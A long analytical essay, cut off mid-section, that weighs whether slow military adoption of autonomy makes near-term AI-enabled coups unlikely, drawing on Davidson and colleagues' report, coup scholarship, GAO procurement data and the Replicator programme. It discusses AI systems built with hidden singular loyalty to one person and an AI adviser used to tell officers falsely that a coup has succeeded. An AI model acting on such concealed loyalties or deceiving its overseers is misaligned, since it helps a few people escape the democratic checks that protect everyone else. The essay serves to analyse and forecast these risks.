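# Slow military adoption of autonomy as an argument against near-term AI-enabled coups

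## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by one person or a small group, in which AI does work that would otherwise need many human supporters. Nobody has carried one out, so the debate about the danger depends on disputed forecasts, including one about soldiers. Some researchers expect that machines will be able to replace soldiers, so that a would-be ruler would no longer need their support. A sceptic can answer that armed forces adopt autonomous weapons slowly, so for a long time there will still be human soldiers who can refuse an order to attack their own government.

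The word "coup" covers two kinds of event. In a military coup, officers use the units they command to take over the state. In an executive coup, someone already in office, usually a head of government, removes the legal limits on the post. Tom Davidson works at Forethought, which researches the consequences of advanced AI. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he gives Venezuela as the best example of a complete executive coup. The country was a fairly healthy democracy for decades and most observers considered it authoritarian by 2020, yet it is hard to name the day its democracy ended.

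### Why a coup needs people

Occupying a parliament takes the cooperation of many people. Officers relay the order, drivers move the troops, soldiers guard the doors, and clerks and engineers keep the state running the next morning. Any of them can refuse, stall, warn the other side or join it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, call this reluctance to cooperate a crucial check on power throughout history. One of their examples is the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the US attorney general and his deputy left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. The next official in line dismissed the prosecutor. Refusal delays a leader and loses him allies, but it stops working once he finds someone willing to carry out the order.

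Conscience is only part of what determines whether soldiers support a coup. In *Seizing Power*, a book on military coups that Davidson summarises on AXRP, Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers want above all to avoid a bloodbath among themselves. Each tries to end up on the winning side, so each does what he expects the rest to do. An army may detest its government and still defend it, because every soldier assumes that the others would arrest him if he rebelled. Plotters try to make soldiers expect the others to join the coup instead. They seize the radio station and announce that the generals are with them, keeping the claim modest enough to be believed. Or they call the top commanders into one room, declare that everyone present has agreed, and see whether anybody objects.

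If Singh is right, a soldier who disapproves of a coup may still let it happen. The human check on coups is strongest where soldiers expect one another to refuse. Davidson thinks the United States is such a place because military personnel there are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too, which makes it hard for a plotter to present a coup as already won. The same expectation would make it hard for an elected president to get active military help with an executive coup.

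Whoever seizes power also needs other people's cooperation afterward. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic government once discontent had spread through society, since a country needs more than soldiers to function. A leader already in office who gradually dismantles a democracy needs helpers for years. He has to give them a justification they can defend to themselves and others, which makes the most brazen steps harder to take.

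### How AI could remove the check

In their April 2025 report, Davidson and colleagues consider AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields useful for seizing power and can control robots good enough to do a soldier's job. They acknowledge broad disagreement about when such AI might arrive, and cite researchers and company heads who thought five or ten years plausible.

They worry about three developments. Institutions could adopt many AI systems with singular loyalty, meaning that the systems obey one person or small group rather than the law or an institution. Developers could give AI systems such a loyalty and hide it from everyone else. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves.

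The argument about soldiers depends mainly on singular loyalty. A leader has to earn and keep a soldier's allegiance, but a machine's allegiance is set by its designers. Davidson and colleagues describe the military AI of 2025 as software that follows instructions, with human operators responsible for the legality of what it does. Without an operator, nobody judges legality unless the designers have built the machine to do so, and they might not. An army would hesitate to field a weapon that can refuse a general's order in a doubtful case, and a head of state who is also commander-in-chief can demand obedience with some apparent legitimacy. In one of the three researchers' hypothetical scenarios, engineers train robot soldiers to follow both the law and the head of state but don't specify what happens when the two conflict.

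On AXRP, Davidson added that current US law might permit robots that simply follow the president, although he thinks such an army would go against the intention of the Constitution. He and his co-authors expect real pressure to make military AI obey the law, but they argue that this pressure could fail.

Davidson and colleagues also accept that militaries will be cautious about fully autonomous systems and that full automation "won't happen overnight". But they argue that competition will weaken this caution, because each state has to keep upgrading its forces for fear that its rivals will pull ahead. They expect this fear to grow once millions of AI systems are inventing weapons faster than any human laboratory could. In a crisis, officials would scrutinise new systems less closely, and commanders could dismiss as speculative the objection that hurried deployment makes a coup easier.

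Davidson and colleagues support this answer by citing studies of military competition between states. Such studies can show that governments fear falling behind, but they do not measure how many years governments then take to field a robot battalion, and the three researchers offer no estimate of their own. Their case therefore leaves the speed of adoption open, and the sceptical argument starts from that gap.

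### From remote control to full autonomy

Whether armies are adopting autonomy slowly depends largely on which machines one counts. *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, an essay written from the standpoint of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks from technology, says that people often conflate several classes of these weapons. This is a serious problem for the coup argument because the classes differ in how many people they leave able to refuse orders.

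A remotely operated system is an uncrewed vehicle that a human steers from a distance, such as a first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies by watching the feed from its camera. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), Jake Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, reports that Russia and Ukraine each build millions of uncrewed systems a year. Most are first-person-view drones, and most of those are only as effective as their pilots. An increasingly common way to avoid radio jamming is to connect the drone to its pilot by fibre-optic cable, which keeps the drone dependent on a human operator.

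Other drones use a little autonomy to deal with the same problem. Some Ukrainian drones have terminal guidance, so if jamming cuts the link after the pilot has picked a target, the drone flies the last stretch without him. Such a weapon is semi-autonomous, meaning that it engages only targets, or kinds of target, that a human operator has selected.

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. If a human watches it and can stop it, it is an operator-supervised weapon. Armed forces have owned such weapons since at least the 1980s. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, described one in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025. The air and missile defences of a US Navy warship have an automatic mode for attacks too fast for humans to react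 to. Once the crew switches it on, the system detects and shoots down incoming missiles. Scharre said that armed forces have seldom used such modes in combat.

The weapon is fully autonomous if no supervisor can intervene. The usual example is the Harpy, a decades-old Israeli munition that circles over an area, searches for air-defence radar signals and dives on a radar when it finds one. The claim that armies have never adopted a fully autonomous weapon is therefore wrong.

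The last group, decision-support systems, consists of software rather than weapons. These systems find, rank or propose targets or plans for humans to approve. The US military uses one, the Maven Smart System, in its air campaign against Iran. Steckler cites an official at the US satellite intelligence agency who said computer vision had raised targeting from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and adding the language model Claude had raised it to 5,000. A person still approves each strike. The pilot or gun crew who carries it out can still refuse, so decision support leaves the human check at that stage mostly intact. But it weakens the check at headquarters, where planners and analysts can also refuse or leak, because an army that processes fifty times as many targets with the same staff depends on fewer of them for each target.

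Knowing that a vehicle is "uncrewed" therefore reveals very little about the risk of a coup, because the term means only that nobody sits inside. A thousand remotely piloted drones in the air still need a thousand pilots, and Steckler notes that many uncrewed systems need a whole crew. Distance may weaken the check somewhat, since a pilot far from the fighting has less reason to fear for his life, but he can still refuse to fly. The number of people needed would fall faster with swarms, in which one pilot directs many drones that coordinate among themselves. Steckler considers swarming immature, and he quotes the head of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes drone guidance, who called its state "overstated" in January 2026.

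A weapon can be called "autonomous" by a modest standard or a demanding one. The Harpy meets the modest standard because it can pick and attack a target on its own. Steckler uses "autonomous drones" only for machines that navigate, make decisions on board and carry out complex operations without human control, and he finds that the uncrewed systems now fighting in Ukraine all still need a human pilot. Davidson and colleagues set a higher standard still, requiring robots and drones that completely replace human soldiers. Even ten thousand Harpies would bring an army no closer to a coup without soldiers, because a Harpy can destroy a radar but cannot hold a ministry or clear a square. When sceptics argue that adoption is slow, what matters is therefore how quickly armies adopt machines that can replace soldiers.

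### The argument in numbered steps

With those terms in place, the sceptical argument looks like this:

1. An AI-enabled coup in the near term needs forces that act without broad human cooperation.
2. Armed forces adopt such systems slowly.
3. Nothing will shorten that delay enough to change the outcome.
4. So an AI-enabled coup is unlikely in the near term.

The adoption lag is the time between when a technology is good enough for a military task and when it is widely used for that task. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, gives the example of early laser-guided bombs in the Vietnam War, which worked before armed forces used them widely. Testing took years, the services quarrelled, and doctrine (the official account of how a force fights) was slow to change. Kreps then contrasts AI with technologies that stalled in this way, so the example is evidence of a past lag but does not show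 whether AI will have one too.

Part of the argument's appeal is that it doesn't depend on doubts about AI progress. Someone who expects machines to surpass human experts by 2030 can accept every premise, because the premises concern what armies buy, test and trust. But very capable AI might itself design the weapons, run the trials and write the training manuals, in which case fast AI progress would shorten the lag in adoption. A sceptic of near-term coups who accepts that AI will progress quickly has to explain why this would not also speed up military procurement.

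Davidson and colleagues also dispute the premise about what a coup needs. Some of the routes to power they describe use no autonomous weapons in the state's own army, for instance an executive coup in which AI supplies the surveillance and the political strategy. If one of those routes is practicable, slow adoption by the army would not block it. Slow adoption would still have some value if it closed off other routes, but the argument would then show only that those routes are blocked, not that near-term AI-enabled coups are ruled out.

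The premise that nothing will shorten the delay is hard to support, because it must hold through every war, cheap new weapon and scare about a rival during the period.

If a sceptic is 80 percent confident in each of the three premises and treats them as independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. The argument alone would then give only modest comfort, though a near-term coup could still be unlikely for unrelated reasons, perhaps because nobody in a position to attempt one wants to.

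How much the argument proves also depends on what "near term" means. A strong version holds that armed forces will remain human-operated for decades, while a weak version holds only that no army will field a force that can replace its soldiers within about five years. Evidence of what armies are developing and testing today is nearly enough to support the weak version, since a weapon that exists only as a design has little chance of replacing soldiers in large numbers by 2031. The strong version requires the causes of delay to persist through changes of government, wars and whatever AI becomes in the 2040s.

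The two versions also differ in how much they weaken the coup warning. The strong version, if true, would rule out for a generation every scenario in which a leader commands a robot army that the state itself has fielded. The weak version is compatible with nearly everything Davidson and colleagues wrote. They name no year for a coup, they say the AI they worry about is far more advanced than the AI of 2025, and they urge governments to prepare before it arrives.

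### Who holds which part

The whole argument, including its conclusion about coups, is hard to find in print. The Future of Life Institute's essay describes a similar gap on a related question. Its author had a strong impression that parts of the effective altruism movement doubted the importance of autonomous weapons, but had not seen anyone make the case in detail or in writing. The argument from slow adoption likewise seems to be more a reaction people have to the coup warning than a position somebody has published and defended. Readers who responded to the warning online mostly raised other matters, such as hackers, or whether a human takeover would be worse than a takeover by AI itself.

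The closest argument to this one on AXRP comes from Davidson. Asked about coups by the heads of AI companies, he said that hundreds of specialised systems from many sources, rather than a single model, will steer the military's drones and vehicles, and that the military checks what it buys because it already worries about Chinese infiltration. He concluded that a company might find it too hard to keep secret control over all these systems. But this is a doubt about whether a plotter could capture an automated army, and it would apply just as well if the army had automated quickly. On the pace of adoption he leans the other way, since he expects a world of autonomous weapons. He roughly estimates a 10 percent chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, a number he called "very made up".

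In "AI as Normal Technology", the best-known case for slow diffusion, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through society gradually, as electricity did, because institutions are cautious and new tools are hard to fit into old routines. But they make an exception for the military. Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*, quotes them as saying that it has "unique dynamics that require a deeper analysis". A sceptic who uses their thesis to argue that armies will adopt AI slowly is therefore applying it to a case they excluded.

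Scott Sullivan, who teaches law at West Point, goes further and argues that armed forces adopt AI faster than civilian institutions do, because war rewards small advantages, taxpayers and foreign civilians bear the consequences of mistakes, and secrecy keeps critics away. His main examples include Lavender and Habsora, which the Israeli army used to go from identifying about 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day. These are decision-support systems, as are the chatbots that the Pentagon has bought for its staff. Sullivan's argument may well hold for such systems without holding for robot soldiers. Steckler's position is closer to Sullivan's than their titles suggest, since he writes that AI is gaining ground in intelligence analysis and decision support, while physical autonomous systems could prove much harder.

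Steckler offers the strongest support for the claim that adoption is slow. He sorts the obstacles facing the US military into eight groups, from technical faults to oversight, and expects them to hold in peacetime and even in a limited war. He offers much weaker support for the claim that nothing will speed adoption up, because he thinks a total war against an equal opponent would lower most of the barriers, though not all, and that many of the technical limits may "evaporate" under sustained research. He writes about whether the United States can keep its military edge and gives no date by which robots could replace soldiers, so he supports neither the five-year nor the decades-long version of the argument.

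Scharre told Rodriguez that warfare by large cooperating swarms will probably arrive over the next several decades, that most drones in Ukraine are remotely controlled, and that armed forces tend to be conservative about such large changes because they cannot know what works until they fight. This is a poor match for the strong version of the argument, because his timescale is for thousands of machines fighting along an entire front at a speed no human can follow. A force able to seize one capital city might need far less than that and might come sooner. Scharre also expects warfare to become more automated, depending ultimately on what works on the battlefield. Senior US officers say they want a human "in the loop" for decisions to use force, but he points out that this is a belief among officers and not official US policy.

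Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) supports the argument in a different way, by examining the institutions that military AI depends on. Lindsay observes that hopes and fears about autonomous weapons have been common in military futurism for more than fifty years. He argues that armed forces that adopt AI will probably need more formal, regulated procedures to make it work, and that they are more likely to use it in orderly settings than in chaotic ones. He is writing about war, but a sceptic could extend the point to military coups, since these overturn the procedures that the machines would need. The point applies less well to an executive coup, in which the leader takes over institutions that are still working.

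## How many people a coup needs, and how autonomy changes the number

The sceptic's first premise is that a near-term AI-enabled coup needs forces that act without broad human cooperation. This fits poorly with the history of ordinary coups. Many plotters succeeded without broad cooperation, using a small force that obeyed them while a much larger one did nothing.

### The force that past coups used

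*Coup d'État* (Luttwak, 2016), the revised edition of a 1968 handbook on overthrowing governments, gives the classic account of how a small force can seize power. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) quotes Luttwak's definition, in which plotters infiltrate "a small but critical segment of the state apparatus" and use it to cut the government off from the rest. Some units outside the plot stay neutral because they are waiting to see who is winning, while others would fight for the government but can't assemble and reach the capital in time. Neither kind of neutrality lasts, so the plotters must strike all their targets almost at once, which takes many more people than the few who made the plan.

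Davidson and colleagues rely on this history to claim that coups have succeeded with "just a few battalions" where the plotters kept other forces from intervening. A battalion has several hundred soldiers, but their three examples, taken from the political scientist Erica De Bruin, involved fewer: 150 soldiers in Gabon in 1963, 60 in Dahomey in 1967 and 10 in Ghana in 1981. The Gabon example is a poor one because the soldiers struck in February 1964, not 1963, and French troops put the president back in office within days.

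The other two examples show that a tiny force can be enough, but not how often it is, because Davidson and colleagues chose them from successful coups. In December 2025, about a dozen plotters attempted another coup in Dahomey, now called Benin, and failed. A scholar who maintains a dataset of coups recounts in Modern Ghana's *Benin's failed coup* that they broadcast from the national television station, occupied a military camp and took the two most senior army officers hostage. Then Nigeria sent fighter jets, a West African regional force joined in, and officers who had been waiting concluded that the government would win.

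The standard source for the overall odds of success is Powell and Thyne's (2011) *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, which counts 457 attempts, of which 227, or 49.7 percent, succeeded. It defines an attempt as an illegal and overt move by the military or other members of the state elite to unseat the chief executive, and a success as holding power for at least seven days. It leaves out plots and rumours, so its success rate covers only people who thought their chances were good enough to act. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which covers 1945 to early 2026, includes conspiracies. It lists 472 completed coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies, so about 54 percent of the attempts succeeded, but only 41 percent of all recorded events ended in a change of power.

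Powell and Thyne record how each attempt ended but not how many soldiers took part, so their data can't show whether 60 men are less likely to succeed than 600. The even odds also don't carry over to rich democracies. Europe had 12 of the 457 attempts, and four of the 12 succeeded. According to Kirkus Reviews' *COUP D'ETAT by Edward Luttwak*, the handbook's preconditions for a coup include economic backwardness, political participation limited to a few people, and centralised government. In the revised edition, Luttwak suggests that stable democracies might become vulnerable after prolonged economic distress.

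### Why the other soldiers stay out

Singh argues in *Seizing power* that soldiers join whichever side they expect to win. He bases this theory on 471 coup attempts and 300 hours of interviews with participants. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), a review of the book, explains that Singh was arguing partly against Luttwak. Luttwak treats a coup as a kind of battle, which the faster and more skilful side wins. Singh answers that both sides belong to the same country and want to govern it, so they avoid heavy force and usually give up or flee when events turn against them.

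His strongest example is the Soviet coup of August 1991. The plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance, but Yeltsin's side persuaded the army and the public that the plotters were decrepit old generals whose troops were deserting them. The plotters came to doubt that their soldiers would obey and called off the attack on the parliament at the last moment. They would not have had this doubt about machines that were certain to obey.

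Another of Singh's findings supports the sceptic's argument. Coups led by senior generals succeed more often than coups led by junior officers, which he attributes to the generals' connections and their control over what other officers hear. Robots have no such influence, so a plotter who replaced a general's division with machines would gain the firepower but lose the general's influence over other officers.

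Orbach accepts the core of the theory but questions how widely it applies. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and his data begin in 1950, which leaves out some informative failed coups. In February 1936, more than a thousand Japanese soldiers occupied large parts of central Tokyo, and some undecided officers were starting to believe the revolt would succeed. It collapsed within days after the emperor ordered the army to suppress it. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters seized a major television station, as Singh would have advised, but the president spoke to the country through an aide's phone and angry crowds surrounded the tanks.

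Ten soldiers were enough for a coup in Ghana while a thousand were too few in Tokyo, because what bystanders believed mattered more than the size of the force. Davidson argues on AXRP that, for the same reason, a plotter who commands a tenth of the military can win even if all the other soldiers dislike him, since it is dangerous for them to ask one another what they think of him.

A coup needs a certain number of people to act and a certain number to stay passive. Autonomous weapons directly reduce the first number, but their effect on the second is much harder to predict.

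### A worked example of refusal

The numbers here are invented to illustrate how the chance of refusal depends on headcount. Suppose a would-be ruler wants 1,000 armed vehicles in the capital. With a crew of three in each, he needs 3,000 people. With one remote operator per vehicle, he needs 1,000. If the vehicles drive and aim themselves and one supervisor watches 50 of them, he needs 20.

Suppose also that each person has a 5 percent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that none of *n* people refuses is then 0.95ⁿ, which is about 36 percent for 20 people and practically zero for 1,000.

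How much one refusal matters depends on what the person does next. If he warns the legislature, his refusal may be enough to ruin the plot. If he stays at home, the plotter loses only the vehicles he controls. With a 5 percent refusal rate, the plotter loses an average of 50 vehicles out of 1,000, whether 20 supervisors control 50 each or 1,000 remote operators control one each. Needing fewer people mainly helps the plotter keep the plot secret and choose whom to recruit. He can interview 20 candidates himself. If that lowers each person's chance of refusing to 1 percent, the chance that all 20 comply is 82 percent, compared with about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 equally loyal people.

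But if Singh is right, soldiers watch one another, and their refusals cluster. Suppose that in nine coups out of ten, soldiers believe the coup has already succeeded, and each refuses with a probability of 0.1 percent. In the tenth, they believe it is failing, and each refuses with a probability of 49 percent. The average refusal rate is still about 5 percent, but the results look very different.

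| Arrangement | People | Average number who refuse | Chance that nobody refuses, if each decides alone | Chance that nobody refuses, if they share a mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew of three per vehicle | 3,000 | 150 | practically nil | 4% |
| One remote operator per vehicle | 1,000 | 50 | practically nil | 33% |
| One supervisor per 50 vehicles | 20 | 1 | 36% | 88% |

A thousand human operators are a much weaker safeguard in the last column than in the one before it. In the extreme case, where everyone makes the same decision, the plotter gets full compliance 95 percent of the time, whether the coup needs 20 people or 3,000. The simple calculation therefore exaggerates both how much protection a crewed army gives and how much automation would take away.

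It also leaves out most of the workforce. Vehicles need fuel, ammunition and repairs, and somebody has to run the headquarters and the radio network. If 500 support workers and 30 staff join the 20 supervisors, and each person decides independently, the chance that nobody refuses is again practically zero. Some of these people will have done their part before they learn what it was for. If 450 of the support workers think they are preparing an exercise, 100 people take part knowingly, and the chance that none of them refuses is about 0.6 percent, compared with 36 percent for the supervisors alone. A plotter who has automated only the driving and the shooting still depends on the people who supply and repair the vehicles, so slow automation of military workshops may protect a country about as well as slow automation of weapons.

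Still, going from 3,000 people to 20 removes most of the people who might refuse, and this can happen with a human in the loop throughout. The generals could truthfully report that a person watches every vehicle and can stop it. This matters for proposals that rely on human control as a safeguard. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) credits human control over nuclear weapons with helping to prevent a worldwide nuclear war, asks whether military AI can leave room for the same kind of disobedience, and suggests that each country might insist on its adversaries keeping humans in control. One sensible person in the right post may be enough to prevent an accidental war, but 20 hand-picked supervisors would offer little resistance to a coup while still satisfying the demand for human control.

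### Routes that need few autonomous weapons or none

Davidson and colleagues describe four ways to stage a coup with military AI, and three of them require the state to have already deployed autonomous weapons widely. For instance, a plotter might gain control of weapons already in service. Slow adoption protects against this because it leaves few such weapons to take over. The sceptic's first premise holds for these three routes, but other routes depend much less on what the army buys.

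An executive coup is the clearest case, because the leader depends at first more on officials than on soldiers. Davidson and colleagues note that governments often have legal powers they barely use because they lack staff. Cheap AI labour would let a leader use these powers fully, for example by watching far more people or enforcing minor laws only against opponents. AI systems could also replace employees who would have refused an order or leaked it. Davidson and colleagues worry most about this happening in bodies meant to check the leader, such as electoral commissions. In their scenario, a head of state keeps the best AI for himself and uses it to win landslide elections. He selectively prosecutes his rivals, stages an attack and blames it on a foreign state, then invokes emergency powers in response and dissolves the legislature.

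That scenario assumes AI with superhuman political skill, but some of the tools are much more ordinary. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems that enable authoritarian practices under different kinds of government. Recurring features included overreliance on automation, centralised personal data and gaps in oversight, and the systems were not necessarily accurate or advanced. The paper covers repression and control rather than seizures of power, so it shows only that a leader could start using such tools without waiting for better AI.

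The sceptic can reply that a leader who ignores a court or cancels an election will eventually need armed people to enforce his decision. Davidson notes that President Trump ran into friction with the US military when he sought its help with protests. But a leader who advances through appointments, lawsuits and friendly election officials may never need to give soldiers an order they could refuse. Venezuela's democracy ended without robot soldiers. The even odds from Powell and Thyne don't apply to this route, because they excluded 52 cases in which the leader himself seized power. The first premise is therefore wrong as it stands for executive coups.

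Internal security forces offer another route. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a dictator could build a totally loyal police force and army of drones and robots and use it to crush uprisings. That warning concerns a ruler who already holds power and wants to keep it, but Davidson and colleagues suggest that a head of state or senior officer could also abuse procurement rules to build a personal guard and later use it to stage a coup. They mention projects of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit as an example of military buying with less oversight than usual.

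A guard of machines would appeal to a ruler because, unlike human soldiers, it would not change sides unless somebody else gained control of it. allAfrica's *Madagascar's Military Power Grab Shows Africa's Coup Problem* recounts how, in October 2025, the elite unit that had helped bring Madagascar's president to power in 2009 sided with protesters and forced him to flee. A machine guard might need only a few hundred machines, so the time an army takes to re-equip itself is a poor guide to how soon a ruler could have one.

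The sceptic has a good answer, at least for the near term. A guard that cannot win over the army has to deter it, and a few hundred machines would face tanks, aircraft and a great many soldiers. People would also notice the guard being built. Davidson and colleagues concede that building a serious force is slow and visible today. The secret buildup they describe depends on AI that can design and manufacture the force without human workers, which is a much stronger assumption than a robot that can guard a door.

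AI could also help an ordinary military plot, in which human soldiers still do the fighting. It could suggest whom to recruit, when to move and what to broadcast. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and the plotters use it to tell them all at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. If coups depend on what officers expect one another to do, such a message could be more useful to a plotter than another thousand vehicles.

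Turkey's 2016 coup attempt suggests that plotters would struggle to control what people believe, even with AI. The plotters made a national broadcast but still could not control what people believed, because the president and the opposition parties had other ways to reach them. Officers who distrusted an AI adviser could likewise phone a colleague, and the government would have its own AI unless the plotters had somehow kept the best systems to themselves. The plotters would also need soldiers at parliament, and those soldiers could refuse to take part. Using AI to reduce the number of planners would not remove the soldiers' ability to refuse, though it might make them less likely to do so.

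### What the remaining soldiers could do

The sceptic's most general reply is that partial automation leaves most of a country's armed people free to resist. An army of 100,000 that has handed a tenth of its posts to machines still has 90,000 soldiers. Even if every machine obeyed the plotter, his side would be badly outnumbered.

Davidson replies that the plotter doesn't need the other nine-tenths of the force. On AXRP he makes this argument about AI systems, saying it would be enough if 10 percent were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. The same reasoning applies to human troops who stay in barracks. The main disagreement is over whether they would stay there, and the history of coups gives only indirect evidence, because no plotter has yet used machines in place of troops.

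Using machines in a coup might make bystanders bolder. Soldiers' reluctance to shoot at soldiers of their own country has helped keep most coups bloodless, but they might not hesitate to destroy a robot. A column of uncrewed vehicles would also suggest to undecided officers that few people had joined the plot, which is the impression a plotter most wants to avoid.

Other considerations suggest that a coup could succeed with fewer people. The Soviet plotters lost heart because they thought their troops would desert, and desertions have often decided which side everyone else took. Machines under the plotters' firm control would not desert, so a threat by the plotters to fight to the end would be more credible, and an officer who expected a long fight against the machines might stay out of it. Scattered units would have only hours to work out who was still loyal and who was in command. In Benin,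 foreign jets helped settle that question for the officers who were waiting, but no neighbour could do the same for the United States or China.

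## Why armed forces are slow to buy and absorb new weapons

The sceptic's second premise is that armed forces are slow to adopt machines that could replace soldiers. No army has fielded a force of such machines, so the evidence comes from how armies buy and use other weapons. Most of it is American, because the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviews the Pentagon's most expensive weapons every year. A state with less bureaucracy or a more obedient legislature might adopt new weapons faster.

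### From requirement to first use

An American weapon usually begins as a requirement, a document in which one of the services sets out what the weapon must do. Until 2025, the service had to take important requirements through a Pentagon-wide review called the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System. The service also competes for funding in the Pentagon's budget request, and Congress decides how much money to provide and for what. The service can then sign a contract with a company to develop the weapon. Engineers build prototypes, testers try them, officials approve production, and the first units receive the weapon and learn to use it.

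The budget step is difficult for experimental projects. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who set up the Pentagon's joint AI centre, told Steckler that asking a House committee for money left him feeling as if he had been "punched in the face for 30 minutes". He needed room to try things that might fail, but the committee wanted him to account for every budget line.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) attributes much of the delay to the practice of fixing requirements before design work starts and then taking each step in sequence. By the time a weapon is finished, the need for it may have passed. In a separate June 2026 report, GAO criticised officials for often measuring success by money spent. According to Legis1's summary of that report, programmes have to secure long-term funding before military leaders fully understand what they need, so officials rush to award large contracts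 before someone moves the money elsewhere.

GAO's annual assessment covers 104 programmes, 75 of them in the most expensive class. Of those 75 weapons, 43 had reached their first units, after an average of 132 months, or 11 years. Another 17 were expected to take an average of 149 months, or about 12 years. The other 15 had no delivery date or a secret one. GAO expects the averages to rise, because several programmes have postponed tests and production decisions without moving their delivery dates. The headline of Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) is wrong, because twelve years is the total time from start to first use, not the delay.

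Averages that count only delivered weapons also leave out those that are never delivered. The Army cancelled its M-10 Booker combat vehicle after more than seven years of development. In late 2025 an Air Force official recommended cancelling the ground control system for GPS satellites, which had taken more than 13 years and $7 billion.

If work on a robot soldier began in 2026 and took the average 11 years, the first units would receive it in 2037. That is too late for a coup within five years, but much sooner than the "decades" in the strong version of the sceptic's argument.

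GAO's figures are also an imperfect measure of the adoption lag. GAO measures from the start of a programme, often years before the technology works, to the point when some units can use the weapon, which may be years before most of the force has it. The Pentagon's fast track, the "middle tier of acquisition", is a better guide to what happens once a technology works. Its programmes are supposed to finish within five years. Of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 started with immature technology, and many of those struggled to produce anything a unit could use. The F-15EX fighter began with technology that already worked and reached full-rate production within five years.

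Davidson and colleagues expect AI that could supply the Pentagon with a robot that already works. Judging by the F-15EX, a service might then need about five years instead of twelve. But the F-15EX is a single example, and a favorable one, because the Air Force had flown earlier F-15s for decades and already had the pilots, mechanics and bases.

The size of the order also matters. A programme enters the most expensive class when its expected research costs exceed $1 billion or its expected purchases exceed $4.5 billion. If a robot soldier costs $50,000, an order for 100,000 would cost $5 billion and put the programme in that class. An order for 500, enough for a presidential guard, would cost $25 million and stay below the threshold, provided a company had already paid for the research. The 12-year average therefore doesn't apply to a guard of a few hundred machines.

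### Replicator

Replicator was an attempt to speed up the ordinary process considerably. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced it on 28 August 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), she wanted to offset China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The plan was to field several thousand autonomous systems cheap enough to lose ("attritable") within 18 to 24 months.

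Nearly every account of the outcome says that the Pentagon had delivered hundreds of drones by the August 2025 deadline. The figure seems to come from one man, T.S. Allen, who directed this part of Replicator. At a panel that month, transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), he said that his team had delivered hundreds by the time he left a couple of months earlier, and that thousands more were on contract and still coming off the assembly line. The exact total is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025), and DefenseScoop (2025) also found the Pentagon unwilling to discuss it.

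The programme still almost certainly missed its goal. Responsible Statecraft reports that in June 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, testified only that it had made "enormous strides towards" fielding several thousand systems. If the Pentagon had reached its target, it would have had good reason to announce it.

The Pentagon had little money for the number of machines Hicks had promised. It moved $300 million from other programmes in the 2023 budget and got another $200 million for 2024. Most of the drones it delivered were Switchblades, loitering munitions that circle before diving on a target, which Steckler prices at roughly $100,000 each. The full $500 million would have bought only about 5,000 of them, and some of it went to other things, including software to let different drones work together.

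Officials gave several explanations for the shortfall, and two who spoke to Steckler blamed bureaucracy. Hicks had chosen to use the services' existing budgets, hoping to avoid creating a new office. The services then insisted on using their existing contracts, which were slower than the alternatives. A committee of officers from several services picked the aircraft, and some of them may have lacked the technical knowledge to choose well. After the committee chose the Switchblade, one office managed the aircraft and another managed the munition.

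Aditi Kumar, who helped run Replicator at the Defense Innovation Unit, defended that arrangement at Brookings. Her unit could have bought the drones itself, but she thought the services would have learned nothing about buying faster if it had. She admitted that running the steps in parallel created handovers between teams that had never met, and she wished she had thought about software earlier, because after Hicks promised thousands of systems, "we all went to hardware". Allen's team spent about six months just gathering the Pentagon's scattered data into a few places where developers could use it.

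Several of the chosen systems also failed repeatedly in tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in DroneXL's *Pentagon AI drone program faces major setbacks* (2025).

Two months after the announcement, Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, told a House hearing that the Pentagon could meet such a timetable only in very limited circumstances and outside its normal budget rules. Replicator mostly stayed inside those rules, so it is good evidence of what happens when senior officials demand speed without changing the process.

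Allen considers Replicator's result a success because he compares it with what units had before, rather than with Hicks's promise, as sceptics do when they cite the programme as proof of slowness. He described an Army brigade that had no modern drones when its commander took over, but in whose recent exercises drones were among the most lethal weapons. He sees going from none to hundreds in under two years as quick, though he thought land forces probably needed ten times as many.

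Even full success would have changed little for the coup argument. The Switchblade is a munition, and several of the other aircraft carry cameras. The Congressional Research Service asks how many people the services would need to operate thousands of such systems, which suggests that the systems would still depend on soldiers.

### Weapons that units leave behind

Units don't always use the weapons they receive. Steckler gives the example of the Army's attempt to pair Apache attack helicopters with Shadow drones, in which his own squadron took part.

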